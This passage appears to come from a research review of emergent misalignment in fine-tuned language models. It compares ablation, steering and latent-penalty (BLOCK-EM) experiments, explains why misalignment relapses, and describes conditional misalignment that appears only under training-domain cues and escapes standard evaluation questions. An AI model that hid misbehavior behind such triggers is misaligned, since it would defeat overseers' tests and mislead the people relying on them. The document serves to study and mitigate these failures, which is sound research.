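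Drake and Eberstadt also tested whether such a direction works outside the model it came from. They took directions from insecure-code fine-tunes and added them to models that shared only their pre-training with the source model. Over three training seeds, the added directions produced a misalignment rate of 2.83%, compared with about 1.1% for random directions. In one of the two largest runs, they added the direction to the base model, which has had no instruction tuning. It gave 71 misaligned answers out of 2,000, compared with 18 with a random direction and 11 with nothing added. A sentiment direction of the same length produced a rate of 0.38%.

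The transplant is specific to the misalignment direction, but the effect is small, and it is evidence of sufficiency rather than necessity. Drake and Eberstadt justify the design by arguing that the base model cannot coherently express the persona when they steer it. This argument is hard to reconcile with their use of the base model as the transplant's recipient.

Nadaf was more careful about where the directions came from. Nadaf extracted a four-dimensional subspace at each of layers 18, 24 and 30 of the original Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct and saved these subspaces before training any of the fine-tunes, so they cannot have been fitted to the fine-tunes' misbehavior.

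Ablating this subspace while a published misaligned fine-tune generated its answers lowered the rate of misaligned answers from 27.9% to 17.7%. Nadaf reports a relative reduction of 36.0%, with a 95% interval from 16.6% to 51.9%. Ablating a random subspace instead raised the rate by 1.6%. The model without fine-tuning had given no misaligned answers in 400 attempts, so the relative reduction is a good estimate of the share of fine-tuning's effect that ablation removed.

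A reset might remove a different share, because Nadaf had checked beforehand that the untouched model's activations already extended appreciably into the subspace.

By the ablation test, the subspace accounts for about a third of the misalignment from fine-tuning, but it looks much more powerful when added. Nadaf added its leading direction to the untouched model at the same three layers, in doses from 10 to 30% of an activation's typical length. As the dose increased, the misalignment rate rose from 0.0% through 0.3%, 5.6% and 19.8% to 45.4%, while a random vector of the same length produced no misaligned answers at any dose. The highest rate is well above the 27.7% in Nadaf's fine-tuned models. However, Nadaf did not scale the doses to the shift that fine-tuning causes, so the 45.4% doesn't give a share induced.

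### Ablation throughout training

For the training-time test, Nadaf fine-tuned the model on risky financial advice and subtracted the component in the subspace at every token and every training step. The ablation also applied to the training signal, so training did not push the earlier layers to write into the subspace at those three points.

Ordinary fine-tuning gave a misalignment rate of 27.7% (95% interval 21.3 to 34.6%). With the subspace ablated throughout, none of the 2,100 answers from three training seeds were misaligned. The ordinary fine-tunes gave misaligned answers to 58 of the 83 questions, so the ablation removed misalignment across a wide range of questions. Ablating a random four-dimensional subspace at each layer instead gave a rate of 27.5%.

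The result held up in several variations, although each of these had only one training run:

- The rate was zero a quarter, half and three quarters of the way through training.
- After a second pass through the data, the rate was 0.02%, compared with 25.3% for ordinary fine-tuning. Softer penalties on misalignment latents have failed at about this point.
- With advice about extreme sports as the training data, the rate fell from 25.9% to 0.0%.

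Drake and Eberstadt ran a similar experiment on a harder case. They fine-tuned the 32B model on insecure code with LoRA while ablating a single persona direction throughout training. This prevented most of the misalignment, lowering the rate from 4.75% to 1.6%, or from 38 answers in 800 to about 13. Ablating a random direction instead only lowered it to 4.4%.

Many differences between the studies could explain why one found a complete effect and the other a partial one. Nadaf ablated four dimensions at each of three middle layers, while Drake and Eberstadt ablated one direction in a band of late layers. The models, the data and the methods for finding the directions also differed. With one training run per condition and so few misaligned answers, the difference between 1.6% and zero may not mean much anyway.

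### Forming a behavior and expressing it

Nadaf's subspace is indispensable during training but accounts for only a third of the misbehavior afterwards. One possible explanation is that, early in training, strengthening a persona in this subspace may be the quickest way to fit the bad advice. Other weights could then adapt to a model that already behaves this way, so that some of the misbehavior comes to run through routes outside the subspace. Ablating the subspace during training would prevent the first step, while ablating it afterwards would leave the later routes intact.

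Nobody has observed this sequence. A test could save the model at many points during ordinary fine-tuning and ablate the subspace in each saved model. If the account is right, the share of misaligned behavior that ablation removes should start high and fall as training continues. The saved models would have to come from very early in training, because Nadaf's ordinary fine-tunes already gave misaligned answers 30% of the time a quarter of the way through.

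Nadaf offers a second explanation, that ablation during generation may be weaker than ablation during training. It acts at three layers of a network that has already adapted, whereas ablation during training shapes every update. As a check, Nadaf built a model whose misalignment came from a single steering direction. With the subspace ablated during generation, none of this model's 2,800 answers were misaligned. Ablation during generation can therefore be fully effective when misbehavior enters through one direction, but that is a much easier case than a real fine-tune.

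The formula for the share removed compares a finished model with the same model after an intervention. It doesn't apply to the 0.0% from ablation throughout training, although it would give 100%, because that figure comes from a model that was trained differently and has different weights. The few-directions claim is about what produces the behavior of a model that is already misaligned, so the relevant figure is 36.0%. The 0.0% matters more to a developer who wants to fine-tune on doubtful data without causing misalignment.

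### Steering away during training

Drake and Eberstadt fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on bad medical advice while steering it away from the persona direction. This roughly doubled the misalignment rate, from an average of 24.2% to 49.7%. The increase was between 23 and 27 percentage points in each of three training seeds. Weaker steering, which they tried with one seed, gave a rate of 37.8%. Steering along random directions of the same length left the rate at or below its usual level.

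Their explanation is that training overcompensated, as in the example of the 9 units. Preventative steering, an established method, uses the same mechanism in reverse. It adds the unwanted vector during fine-tuning, so that training pushes the weights less toward producing it, and leaves the vector out afterwards. *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* (2026) tests this method with vectors for sycophancy and hallucination, and compares it with subtracting the vector from the original model during generation.

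The doubling is good evidence that the persona direction is involved when a model learns from bad medical advice, since random directions had no such effect. But it does not measure how much of the ordinary 24% depends on the direction.

Drake and Eberstadt conclude that removing the direction can backfire when the training data is openly harmful, but in this experiment they steered away from the direction instead of ablating it. Nadaf ablated a persona subspace while training on openly harmful financial and sports advice, and misalignment did not develop.

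Nadaf therefore attributes the reversal to the choice of operation, and points out that ablation lowered misalignment in Drake and Eberstadt's own medical experiment. But that comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the operation, because the timing and model size also changed. Drake and Eberstadt ablated the direction in a finished 32B model but steered a 7B model during training. Ablating the direction throughout full fine-tuning of the 7B model on the same medical data would settle the question.

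Drake and Eberstadt also steered a model toward the persona while training it on code. This produced no more misalignment than steering along a random direction, and they take this as evidence that steering along one direction cannot instill the behavior. But their compensation account predicts the same result. If researchers add the vector during training, training has to change the weights less to produce it, so the model should be no worse once the vector is removed.

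### Fine-tunes that do not use the direction

Whether a direction is necessary also depends on whether a fine-tune uses it. Drake and Eberstadt measured how training on insecure code shifted the 32B model's activations on average, and calculated the cosine between this shift and the persona direction.

| Method | Misalignment rate | Cosine with the persona direction |
|---|---|---|
| LoRA, rank 1 | 10.4% | +0.17 |
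| LoRA, rank 32 | 5.1% | +0.11 |
| LoRA, rank 64 | 1.3% | +0.05 |
| Full fine-tuning | 0.3% | −0.10 |

With LoRA, a higher rank meant less misalignment and less movement toward the persona. Full fine-tuning moved the model slightly away from the persona. The cosine with the persona direction was negative in all four full fine-tuning runs with different seeds, but this was not specific to harmful data, since the average was −0.073 for insecure code and −0.065 for secure code. LoRA on secure code gave a cosine of about zero, so only the combination of LoRA and insecure code moved the model toward the persona.

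Drake and Eberstadt think that a low-rank adapter has too few free parameters to learn the skill of writing insecure code, so training strengthens an existing persona that would write such code anyway, while full fine-tuning can learn the skill directly. They show that nudging the original model's activations toward the persona lowers the loss on insecure code, with a slope of −0.52, while nudging them in a random direction has almost no effect. After full fine-tuning, the slope toward the persona is only −0.004.

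The shortcut account is plausible, but the slope for secure code was −0.37, about 70% as steep. If the slope determined whether LoRA strengthens the persona, secure code should show much of the same effect, but it showed none.

Bad medical advice made the model misaligned even with full fine-tuning, and ablating the direction reduced that misalignment from 21.4% to 9.8%. When Drake and Eberstadt rebuilt the fine-tuned model from low-rank approximations of its weight changes, the misalignment returned only gradually as they raised the rank. Ablating a single direction in the activations can therefore halve a behavior that depends on a weight change spread over many dimensions.

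The contrast between LoRA and full fine-tuning on code may not generalize far, even within the same model family. At 7B and 14B, LoRA on insecure code produced misalignment rates of at most about 2% at every rank, which left little for a direction to explain. Nadaf's results all come from LoRA fine-tuning of one 14B model. Together, the two studies provide a fair amount of evidence about Qwen2.5 but very little about other families.

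### How general damage can pass for necessity

An intervention may lower the misalignment rate because it harms the model generally. The most obvious sign is garbled text. *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024) explains that ablation can cause this because setting a component to zero may put the activation somewhere that has no meaning for the model. Hermes Eagle RWKV v5 produced nonsense after this kind of ablation. However, *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018) found that in small image classifiers, setting components to zero did less damage than setting them to their average.

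Garbled text cannot explain Nadaf's 0.0%, because the average coherence score rose from 85.9 to 96.3. A more serious possibility is that the ablation stopped the model from learning anything from the bad data.

Nadaf hoped to prevent broad misalignment while preserving the narrow behavior, which here means giving reckless answers to financial questions. The standard set in advance allowed the proportion of reckless answers to fall by at most 5 percentage points, but it fell from 0.902 to 0.000. A model that had learned nothing from the harmful training would also show no reckless financial advice and no broad misalignment. The average alignment scores fit this explanation too. The ordinary fine-tunes scored 34 and the ablated ones about 93, close to the 95 scored by the original model with a weak random vector added.

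Nadaf notes that the collapse is not independent evidence of damage, because the same judge score defines both measures. An answer counts as broadly misaligned if its alignment score is below 30, and as narrowly misaligned if it scores below 50 on a financial question, so anything that raises alignment everywhere brings both measures to zero. For the same reason, it is not reassuring that a harmless fine-tune kept its narrow behavior perfectly under the same ablation, since an aligned model passes that test whatever it has learned.

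Reckless financial advice may itself be an expression of the bad persona. In that case, no intervention could remove the persona and keep the advice, and the collapse would be just what the few-directions claim predicts. But the results fit equally well if the ablation removed the ability to represent any bad character, or blocked learning altogether. Three fairly cheap measurements would help to separate these explanations:

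- The training loss at the end of the ablated run would show whether the model had learned to predict the bad advice.
- Testing the model with the ablation still running would show whether it had learned something that appears only in that state. Nadaf switched the ablation off before every test.
- Asking the model to portray a villain would show whether it can still represent a bad character.

Nadaf has a set of prompts for the last of these but did not use it on the ablated models. Nadaf did use it in a related experiment, which prevented LoRA from writing into eight weight directions that several misaligned fine-tunes share. This constraint lowered the log-probability margin for misaligned answers by 0.54 nats, compared with 0.15 for a random set of directions. It also lowered the margin for portraying a bad character on request from 9.31 to 3.50, while the random constraint left it at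 9.56, so constraining the shared directions clearly damaged more than the tendency to misbehave.

Insecure code is a better test case than bad advice because a model can write unsafe code without playing a bad character. The coding skill and the misalignment also develop at different times in training. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found that seven fine-tunes that became broadly misaligned had learned, on average, 93% of the insecure-coding skill by the last checkpoint before the misalignment appeared.

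When Drake and Eberstadt ablated the persona direction throughout training, the model still wrote insecure code 8.0% of the time, compared with 10.4% when they ablated a random direction. They take this to mean that the model retained the skill. But the same chart shows 27.8% for an ordinary fine-tune. If the figures are comparable, ablating even a random direction during training removed much of the skill, and ablating the persona direction removed only slightly more.

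Another useful check is to count both the prompts where ablation stops a behavior and the prompts where it starts one, because general damage should do some of both. When Jalal-Kamali ablated the direction for clarifying questions, the model stopped asking them on 14 prompts and started on 2 in one half of the data. In the other half, it stopped on 18 and started on none. Because nearly all the changes were stops, the ablation seems to have removed a specific tendency.

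### How fair the random controls are

Nadaf's random ablation matched the persona ablation in rank, layers and operation, but it almost certainly deleted much less of the model's activations. On average, a random four-dimensional subspace contains only 4/5,120 of an activation's squared length, or 0.08%. Nadaf's preliminary check required the untouched model's typical component along at least one dimension of the persona subspace to be at least 5% of an activation's length, so that dimension alone would contain at least 0.25% of the squared length.

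Gaps like this are normal for directions learned from data. *Probing Spectrum-Like Organization of States of Mind in Transformer Representation Spaces* (2025) found that learned directions accounted for 1.63 to 4.82% of the variance, while random ones averaged between 0.049 and 0.259%. The paper's second, more informative control was a direction learned from the same data with shuffled labels, and removing it did little harm. Nadaf could have run a similar control by extracting a subspace after shuffling the "reckless" and "careful" descriptions.

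Nadaf acknowledges the mismatch and did not run a control matched for usage. The main control also used the same random subspace for all three training seeds. The contrast between 0.0% and 27.5% therefore shows that the persona subspace matters more than a random one, but ablating some other heavily used subspace might have prevented the misalignment just as well.

The first of two further controls tests whether ablating the persona subspace prevented misalignment by interfering with the assistant in general. It might have done so because the subspace overlaps, with a cosine of 0.565, with a direction that separates the model's default assistant character from other characters. Nadaf made the subspace perpendicular to this assistant direction and repeated the training. The misalignment rate was again 0.0%, and the average alignment score was 92.4. This is strong evidence against that explanation,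 though it comes from one run.

The other control was for writing style. Nadaf used the same extraction method with descriptions such as "formal" and "casual", then compared the resulting subspace with the persona subspace. The overlap was 0.182 on a scale where 1 means identical, so about 82% of the persona subspace lies outside the style subspace. The two are still clearly related, since a random subspace would have an overlap of about 0.002.

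However, the style control is only a geometric comparison. *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (2026) distinguishes what a direction represents from what a model needs, and tests the second by removal. Nadaf did not ablate the style subspace during training, which would have been a good control because it is a meaningful subspace of the same rank that the model presumably uses heavily.

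### Removing the subspace from the weights

Ablation during training was very effective, but preventing the weights from writing into the subspace made no difference. Nadaf tried this by removing the subspace's component from every update to the LoRA adapters, which modified only the two matrices in each layer that write into the residual stream. The misalignment rate was 26.6%, compared with 26.7% without the intervention, and the model learned the narrow behavior about equally well.

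The likely reason is that a layer can affect the subspace without writing into it. An update may change another part of the activations, and later layers may turn that change into movement along the persona directions. Keeping only the updates inside the subspace gave a misalignment rate of 11.5%, and the narrow behavior fell to 0.507. So a subspace can matter a great deal in the activations even if the weights change elsewhere.

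Nadaf also tried three ways of editing the weights directly, without further training:

- In the untouched model, Nadaf looked for a part of the misaligned disposition that was separate from the ability to portray bad characters, and removed it. The margin for misaligned answers fell by 0.23 nats and the margin for portraying bad characters by 0.46, so the edit was not selective.
- In three published misaligned fine-tunes, Nadaf removed the part of the weight changes that lay in the persona subspace. This was only about 0.3% of the total change, and removing it did not reliably reduce misalignment more than it reduced the narrow behavior.
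- In the untouched model, Nadaf removed the persona subspace from the output of six matrices, then added the persona direction to the activations. The margin for misaligned answers began to rise at the same dose as in the unedited model, and rose about 21% more steeply.

Nadaf then extracted the persona subspace again from the model with the six edited matrices. About 97% of the new subspace lay inside the one that the edit had cleared. The model has two such matrices in each of its 48 layers, and the 90 unedited ones could still write into the subspace. Nadaf describes the subspace as having re-formed, but the edited weights did not change back, because no training took place after the edit.

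The edit also had little chance of passing the test in which Nadaf added the direction to the activations, because it changed how much the six matrices write into the subspace but not how later layers respond to activity there. The experiment shows that clearing a subspace from a few matrices doesn't remove it from the activations. It leaves open whether a more thorough edit would work. The effect on the misalignment rate is also unknown, because Nadaf measured only margins in these three tests.

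## What remains after removal

Ablating the best-supported directions in finished models left nearly half of the misalignment in Drake and Eberstadt's medical fine-tune and nearly two thirds in Nadaf's test. This could mean that most of the misbehavior depends on something other than a few directions, or that the experiments missed part of the right subspace. The residual rate alone can't distinguish between these explanations, but further tests on the same models can.

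### Six possible sources

| Possible source | Test | Result that would point to it |
|---|---|---|
| A badly estimated direction | Estimate it again from many more answers | The residual shrinks with no increase in the number of directions |
| Too few directions | Add directions until the curve flattens | The residual keeps falling, and faster than with random directions |
| Other layers | Ablate at every layer, or measure the component at later layers | The component reappears after the ablated layer |
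| A parallel route | Repeat the search on the treated model, and restore the original model's whole activation state | New directions turn up, and restoring the state removes what ablation left |
| A nonlinear code | Train a nonlinear classifier on the ablated activations | It still separates misaligned from aligned answers when a linear one cannot |
| Judge error | Have people label answers from the treated model | The residual disappears after correction |

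Estimation error can be large in a space of thousands of dimensions. Suppose the misaligned and aligned averages differ by 10 units along one direction, while individual answers vary by 1 unit in each of 5,120 coordinates. Averaging 100 misaligned answers leaves noise with a squared length of 5,120/100, or about 51, compared with a true squared length of 100. The squared cosine between the estimated and true directions is 100/151, so ablating the estimate removes only 66% of the 10-unit difference along the true direction. With 1,000 answers, it would remove 95%.

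Ablating a direction taken from another model can increase misaligned behavior. Li and colleagues found that ablating a direction from an insecure-code fine-tune raised the misalignment rate of a medical fine-tune, whereas ablating the medical model's own direction lowered it.

Vetter and colleagues also lacked the resources to search every layer for latents, and acknowledge that they may have missed relevant ones outside the few layers they analyzed.

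A parallel route is harder to identify because ablation can change what the rest of the network does. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found that later components often compensate for an ablated one, which masks its importance. Misbehavior that remains after ablation might therefore come from a backup route that was inactive before.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, propose a simpler explanation. In four models that judged statements true or false, they found one or two neurons that carried 53 to 57% of the effect on the verdict. They weakened the signal in those neurons step by step and measured 81 later directions. The contributions of 52 moved against the signal, roughly in proportion to its strength, and those of 16 moved with it. Most of the apparent compensation therefore came from opposition that was already present before the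 signal was weakened.

Suppose a direction adds 10 units toward a misaligned answer and a counterweight subtracts 30% of whatever the direction adds. Their combined effect is 7 units, so ablating the direction removes only 7 units. The 3-unit shortfall comes from the counterweight, not from a second route to misbehavior. Ablating the direction gradually would help distinguish a counterweight from a backup, since a backup that switches on at some point would bend the curve of misaligned behavior against the amount ablated. Nobody has yet shown that counterweights matter in emergent misalignment.

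A nonlinear code would make the usual search fail for a different reason. Suppose a model gives misaligned answers when two coordinates have the same sign, as in (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and aligned answers when the signs differ, as in (1, −1) and (−1, 1). Both groups average to (0, 0), so the difference of means is zero. The behavior depends on only two directions, which is consistent with the few-directions claim, but comparing averages cannot find them.

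*Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) notes that nonlinear classifiers can easily recover an attribute after linear erasure. But recovering information doesn't show that the model uses it. *When a Conceptor Complement Becomes Gain* (2026) similarly notes that linear classifiers fitted after erasure measure how easily information can be read out, not how the model would answer. If a classifier succeeds on ablated activations, the next step is to alter what it detects and see whether the misalignment rate changes.

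Judge error is the easiest source to correct for. Let $p$ be the measured misalignment rate, $q_1$ the share of truly misaligned answers that the judge flags, and $q_0$ the share of truly aligned answers that it passes. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) gives a standard correction, which in this setting is

$$\text{corrected rate} = \frac{p + q_0 - 1}{q_0 + q_1 - 1}$$

With $q_1 = 0.90$ and $q_0 = 0.98$, correcting for judge errors lowers a measured residual of 3% to 1.1% but hardly changes a measured rate of 20%, so false alarms can make up most of a small residual. They don't affect the share removed, however, if the same judge also scored the original model and the judge's error rates stay the same throughout, because the correction then rescales the numerator and denominator equally. Those rates may change if ablation alters the style of the answers, so people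 should label answers from the treated model too. Vetter and colleagues cite a check in which a judge agreed with two human annotators on 91% and 93% of answers. Even the higher figure leaves disagreement on 7% of answers, which is more than a 3% residual.

### BLOCK-EM: penalizing twenty latents

The most thorough investigation of the remaining misalignment comes from work on preventing misalignment during training. In *BLOCK-EM* (ICML 2026), Muhammed Ustaomeroglu and Guannan Qu fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 5,900 examples of bad financial advice while penalizing changes in twenty SAE latents at layer 20 of 32.

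To choose the latents, they compared the original model with an ordinary misaligned fine-tune on 44 prompts and took the 250 latents whose activity had risen most and the 250 whose activity had fallen most. They steered with these candidates and kept twenty that could both induce misalignment in the original model and reduce it in the fine-tune. Then they started again from the original model and trained it with the loss

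$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{total}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} + \lambda\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{block}}$$

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{block}} = \mathbb{E}_{x,t}\left[\sum_{k \in K^+} \max\left(0,\ z_k - z_k^{\text{base}}\right)^2 + \sum_{k \in K^-} \max\left(0,\ z_k^{\text{base}} - z_k\right)^2\right]$$

Here $\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}$ is the ordinary fine-tuning loss and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. Latent $k$ has activity $z_k$ in the model being trained and $z_k^{\text{base}}$ in a frozen copy of the original, both at token $t$ of training answer $x$. The set $K^+$ contains the latents that misaligned training strengthens, and $K^-$ contains those it weakens. For example, if a latent in $K^+$ has an activity of 2 in the original model, it adds 9 to the penalty if its activity rises to 5 and nothing if it falls to 1.

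Ustaomeroglu and Qu tested the models on 29 prompts that they had not used to select latents, and averaged the verdicts of two judge models. Without the penalty, 40% of answers were misaligned, compared with none in the original model. A moderate penalty of $\lambda = 10^3$ cut this to 21% with little incoherence. At $\lambda = 10^5$ the rate was 2.8%, but 12% of answers were incoherent, a category that here includes satirical and off-topic answers. Even if all of those would otherwise have been misaligned, the rate would have been about 15%, so most of the improvement is real. When they froze layers 21 to 32 during training, misalignment fell from 38% to 3% and incoherence stayed near its usual level.

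Penalizing the same twenty latents also reduced misalignment with other training data. Averaged over six domains, a penalty of $\lambda = 13{,}000$ reduced it by 93% and raised incoherence by 2.7 percentage points. The models gave the bad advice they had been trained to give only about 4% less often, so they had still learned the narrow task. Penalizing twenty random latents did not reduce misalignment, and penalizing the twenty whose activity had shifted most reduced it only partly.

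The researchers also varied the number of penalized latents from 1 to 20, which is similar to adding directions until the curve flattens. Misalignment fell as they penalized more latents, with a marked drop at around 13. Penalizing only the three latents added between 10 and 13 had little effect, so the drop came from the size of the set rather than those three in particular. In other experiments with up to 100 latents, larger sets generally reduced misalignment further but also tended to weaken the narrow behavior. The curve therefore doesn't show a clear number of directions that make up the whole mechanism.

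Like Nadaf's training-time result, the 93% is not a share removed.

### Why the misalignment came back

All these results come from a single pass through the training data. With further passes, misalignment gradually returned even under strong penalties. After two passes at $\lambda = 3{,}000$, one model gave misaligned answers about 32% of the time. The penalty term stayed near zero throughout, so the twenty latents had not simply become active again. Ustaomeroglu and Qu considered three explanations, which can be true together:

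- The latents changed their meaning during training, so the penalty no longer acted on the right thing.
- Layers 21 to 32, which the penalty does not constrain, learned to produce misalignment from a harmless state at layer 20.
- The twenty latents did not cover every direction at layer 20 that can lead to misalignment, and training shifted to others.

The evidence against a change of meaning is the weakest. The SAE reconstructed layer-20 activations about as accurately as before, which suggests that its directions still fit the model. But it could do so even if later layers had begun to respond differently to a particular latent. Steering the relapsed model with the original twenty latents would be a more direct check.

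Misalignment still returned when the long training was repeated with the later layers (21 to 32) frozen, so changes in those layers are not necessary for misalignment to return.

They then used activation patching on the relapsed model whose later layers had been free to change. At each generated token, they ran the original model on the same text and copied its entire layer-20 activation into the relapsed model. Misalignment fell to 0%, with no incoherent answers and 2% refusals. The altered later layers were still in place, so they were not enough on their own to produce misalignment either. Copying activations only while the model read the prompt reduced misalignment less, and worked better at earlier layers than at later ones.

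Restoring the whole state shows that the cause lies at or before layer 20. It doesn't show that the cause is small, because the patch replaces all 4,096 numbers in the activation and undoes everything that training changed there. One could narrow down the cause by restoring only the part of the activation that the SAE reconstructs, then only the reconstruction error. The result of zero is also imprecise, because with one answer to each of 29 prompts it would be compatible with a true rate of nearly 10%.

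Ustaomeroglu and Qu looked for the missing directions by repeating the search for latents on the relapsed model. They scored each latent by the misalignment it could add to the original model plus the amount it could remove from the misaligned one. The twenty best new latents averaged 14 percentage points, compared with 24 for the original set. The relapsed model therefore has other directions at layer 20 with a considerable effect. However, the search picks the best of many candidates, so it would probably find a few effective latents in any model. Running it on a harmless fine-tune would show how high scores get from selection alone.

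Finally, they combined latents from both searches into a set of 100 and repeated the long training. Misalignment stayed consistently lower than with the original twenty but did not disappear. This fits the explanation that the first set was incomplete. However, the new set is five times as large, and their one-pass experiments had shown that the number of latents matters much more than their source. Repeating the training with 100 latents chosen without the relapsed model would show whether the improvement came from the new latents or from the larger set.

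Incomplete coverage is still the best explanation of the relapse, and it rules out these twenty latents as the only possible route to misalignment. The relapse is weaker evidence about an ordinary fine-tune, because a penalty pushes training toward other ways to fit the data, and the relapsed model may therefore use directions that an unpenalized model never would. Measuring how much of the ordinary model's 40% depends on the twenty latents would require resetting all of them together in that model.

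Concept ablation fine-tuning, which Helena Casademunt and colleagues introduced in 2025, removes directions during training instead of penalizing changes in them. Nadaf, who uses much the same operation, reports that it reduced misalignment about tenfold and that finding the directions requires first completing a fine-tune that produces a misaligned model. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* says the method balances safety and task performance better than stopping training early, but requires interpretability work for each model. Removal may be harder to evade than a penalty, since Nadaf's ablated model did not relapse on a second pass. However, that study also differs from BLOCK-EM in model, data and number of layers.

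### Features that fine-tuning weakens

Most searches target directions that become more active in misaligned models. OpenAI also examined the 1,000 latents in GPT-4o whose activity fell most after training on bad advice. Many of the most effective of these latents relate to answering questions or giving advice, with labels such as "explanatory content" and "supportive peer advice".

The latent whose activation fell most seems to mark the model's usual assistant character. In conversations it is most active where the assistant's message begins, and on web pages it responds to instructional writing. Raising it brought misalignment below 1% in all of OpenAI's misaligned models while keeping incoherence below 1%, whereas the other latents that restored good behavior increased incoherence. Vetter and colleagues found similar latents in open-weight models. Raising one associated with claims about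 the assistant's role lowered the misalignment rate of Llama's medical fine-tune from 22.9% to 1.7%.

OpenAI found that many of the latents that best restored good behavior caused little misalignment when suppressed in the original model. It therefore calls them protective, and describes the persona latents whose activation rises as active drivers. So although these results seem to suggest that the models misbehave because they have lost their assistant character, that loss may not explain the misbehavior on its own.

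A latent can repair behavior that its loss did not cause. Suppose, for example, that an answer is misaligned whenever the persona's push is stronger than the assistant's.

| Condition | Persona | Assistant | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 1 | 3 | Aligned |
| Fine-tuned model | 4 | 2 | Misaligned |
| Fine-tuned, assistant raised by 3 | 4 | 5 | Aligned |
| Fine-tuned, assistant restored to 3 | 4 | 3 | Misaligned |
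| Fine-tuned, persona restored to 1 | 1 | 2 | Aligned |
| Original, assistant lowered to 2 | 1 | 2 | Aligned |

Raising the assistant latent far enough repairs the model completely, but restoring it to its original level does nothing, and lowering it in the original model causes no harm. OpenAI used the same fixed strength for every latent, 0.4 times the typical length of an activation, so its result resembles the third row. That result shows that the latent can outweigh whatever causes the misbehavior. Resetting the latent to its level in the original model would show how much its decline contributed to the misbehavior. As in the two-route example, several changes could each appear to account for most of the effect, so restoring good behavior through one latent does not rule out other causes.

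The decline in assistant features may still contribute. In *BLOCK-EM*, penalizing both the latents that rise and those that fall worked better than penalizing either group alone. Ablating persona directions leaves any loss of assistant features in place, which could account for part of the misaligned behavior that remains. Ablating the assistant directions as well would not help, because it would remove what is left of them, and only a reset can restore the activity lost in fine-tuning.

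### Latents that activation differences miss

A small change in a latent's activity, in either direction, can have a large effect on the answer if later layers are very sensitive to that latent. BLOCK-EM's search would also miss such latents, because it tests only the 500 whose activity changed most.

Dupre la Tour and Mossing compared this kind of ranking with their attribution method, which also accounts for how strongly a latent affects the answer. For the model trained on inaccurate health information, they took the top 100 latents from each ranking and steered with each one. The attribution list contained more latents that could move a model toward or away from misalignment, and their average effect was larger. The same was true for a model that validated users' beliefs in undesirable ways.

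The comparison is fair to both methods because steering tests the latents independently of how the researchers found them. Attribution also needs only the misaligned model and good and bad answers to the same prompts. The researchers expect attribution's advantage to grow when training changes many behaviors at once, because more of the activity differences will then be unrelated to misalignment.

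Attribution can also miss important latents. Its linear approximation can be nearly flat when a latent is already so active that small changes make no difference, even though removing the latent altogether might change the answer. A careful search for the source of a residual would therefore use both rankings, then ablate or reset the combined set.

### When a residual of zero is too low

A measured residual can also understate the misalignment that remains. In *Conditional misalignment*, Jan Dubiński and colleagues show that a model can pass the standard questions and still be broadly misaligned when a prompt resembles its training data. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code mixed with harmless conversations. Even when 90% of the data was insecure code, fewer than 0.4% of the model's answers to the standard questions were misaligned. When a system prompt told it to format its answers as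 Python strings, the rate was 25.0%.

Less misaligned behavior remained after other treatments. After training on insecure code and then on 10,000 harmless examples, GPT-4o gave almost no misaligned answers to the standard questions and gave them 0.41% of the time with the coding prompt. GPT-4.1 fine-tuned on insecure code for educational purposes, the control that was supposed to prevent emergent misalignment, gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time when the questions mentioned preparing class materials.

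Models can show this pattern without harmless training data. *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment* describes three models trained only on bad medical advice, always with an instruction to answer between two tags. They gave misaligned answers 12.2 to 22.8% of the time with the instruction and 0.0 to 1.0% without it.

The prompts can therefore affect how much misaligned behavior a treatment appears to remove. Mai and Kaczér (*ContextLift*, 2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on bad advice, with and without 20% added safety data. They asked questions both on their own and after a sentence in which the user describes a situation from the training domain. The reductions in the table come from their misalignment rates among coherent answers.

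| Bad advice | Plain questions | Reduction | With a cue | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security | 36.0% → 1.9% | 95% | 63.4% → 18.9% | 70% |
| Legal | 37.7% → 2.9% | 92% | 69.5% → 41.9% | 40% |
| Medical | 34.4% → 5.6% | 84% | 75.3% → 58.2% | 23% |

The true reductions with a cue may be even smaller, because about 40% of the untreated models' cued answers were incoherent, which inflates the starting rates. The treated models' rates were still 17.0%, 35.9% and 52.4% on prompts that nobody could read as requests for domain advice, so the models were not simply mistaking the cue for such a request. Cues about unrelated everyday matters had a much smaller effect, with rates of 1.1%, 1.7% and 11.7%.

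These experiments changed the training data and did not ablate any directions, so they don't show that ablation hides misalignment in the same way. They do show that an ablation study should put each question to the original, fine-tuned and ablated models in three forms: plain, with a cue from the training domain, and with an unrelated cue. The share of misaligned behavior that ablation removes may differ between the three forms. If a model misbehaves only with a cue, its plain answers also contain almost no misaligned behavior from which to estimate a direction.

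Testing more cues can reveal misalignment but cannot prove that none is left. Mai and Kaczér point out that finding none under their cues does not rule out other triggers. A residual of zero applies only to the questions and cues tested, so it cannot establish that a few directions are the only route to misalignment in every context where the fine-tuned model misbehaves.

BLOCK-EM's low misalignment rates seem more likely than Nadaf's to rise when a user mentions money. Models trained with BLOCK-EM's penalty still give bad financial advice when asked for it, and the 29 evaluation prompts were not designed to resemble their financial training data. Nadaf's ablated models, by contrast, stopped giving reckless answers even to financial questions, which are about as close to the training data as a prompt can be.

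## Consistency across seeds, datasets and models

Most of the shares reported so far describe a single training run and a direction found for that run. The fifth, more general strength of the few-directions claim is that the same few directions work for every model and dataset. To test it, researchers have to change the run, the data or the model, then check whether the direction still works and accounts for a similar share.

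### What can change between experiments

- Sampling seed: this fixes the random choices a model makes while it writes. Syed (2026), in *Actionable Activation Directions for Detecting and Mitigating Emergent Misalignment*, counted how often a fine-tuned Llama model put unwanted code into its answers to 115 prompts. The same weights gave 72 such answers in one pass and 83 in another.
- Training seed: this fixes the order of the examples and the random starting values of a LoRA adapter.
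- Narrow dataset: the subject and the kind of harm, such as bad medical advice.
- Data format: the same content can take the form of a conversation or of a coding task.
- Fine-tuning method: LoRA or full fine-tuning, which gave very different results on insecure code.
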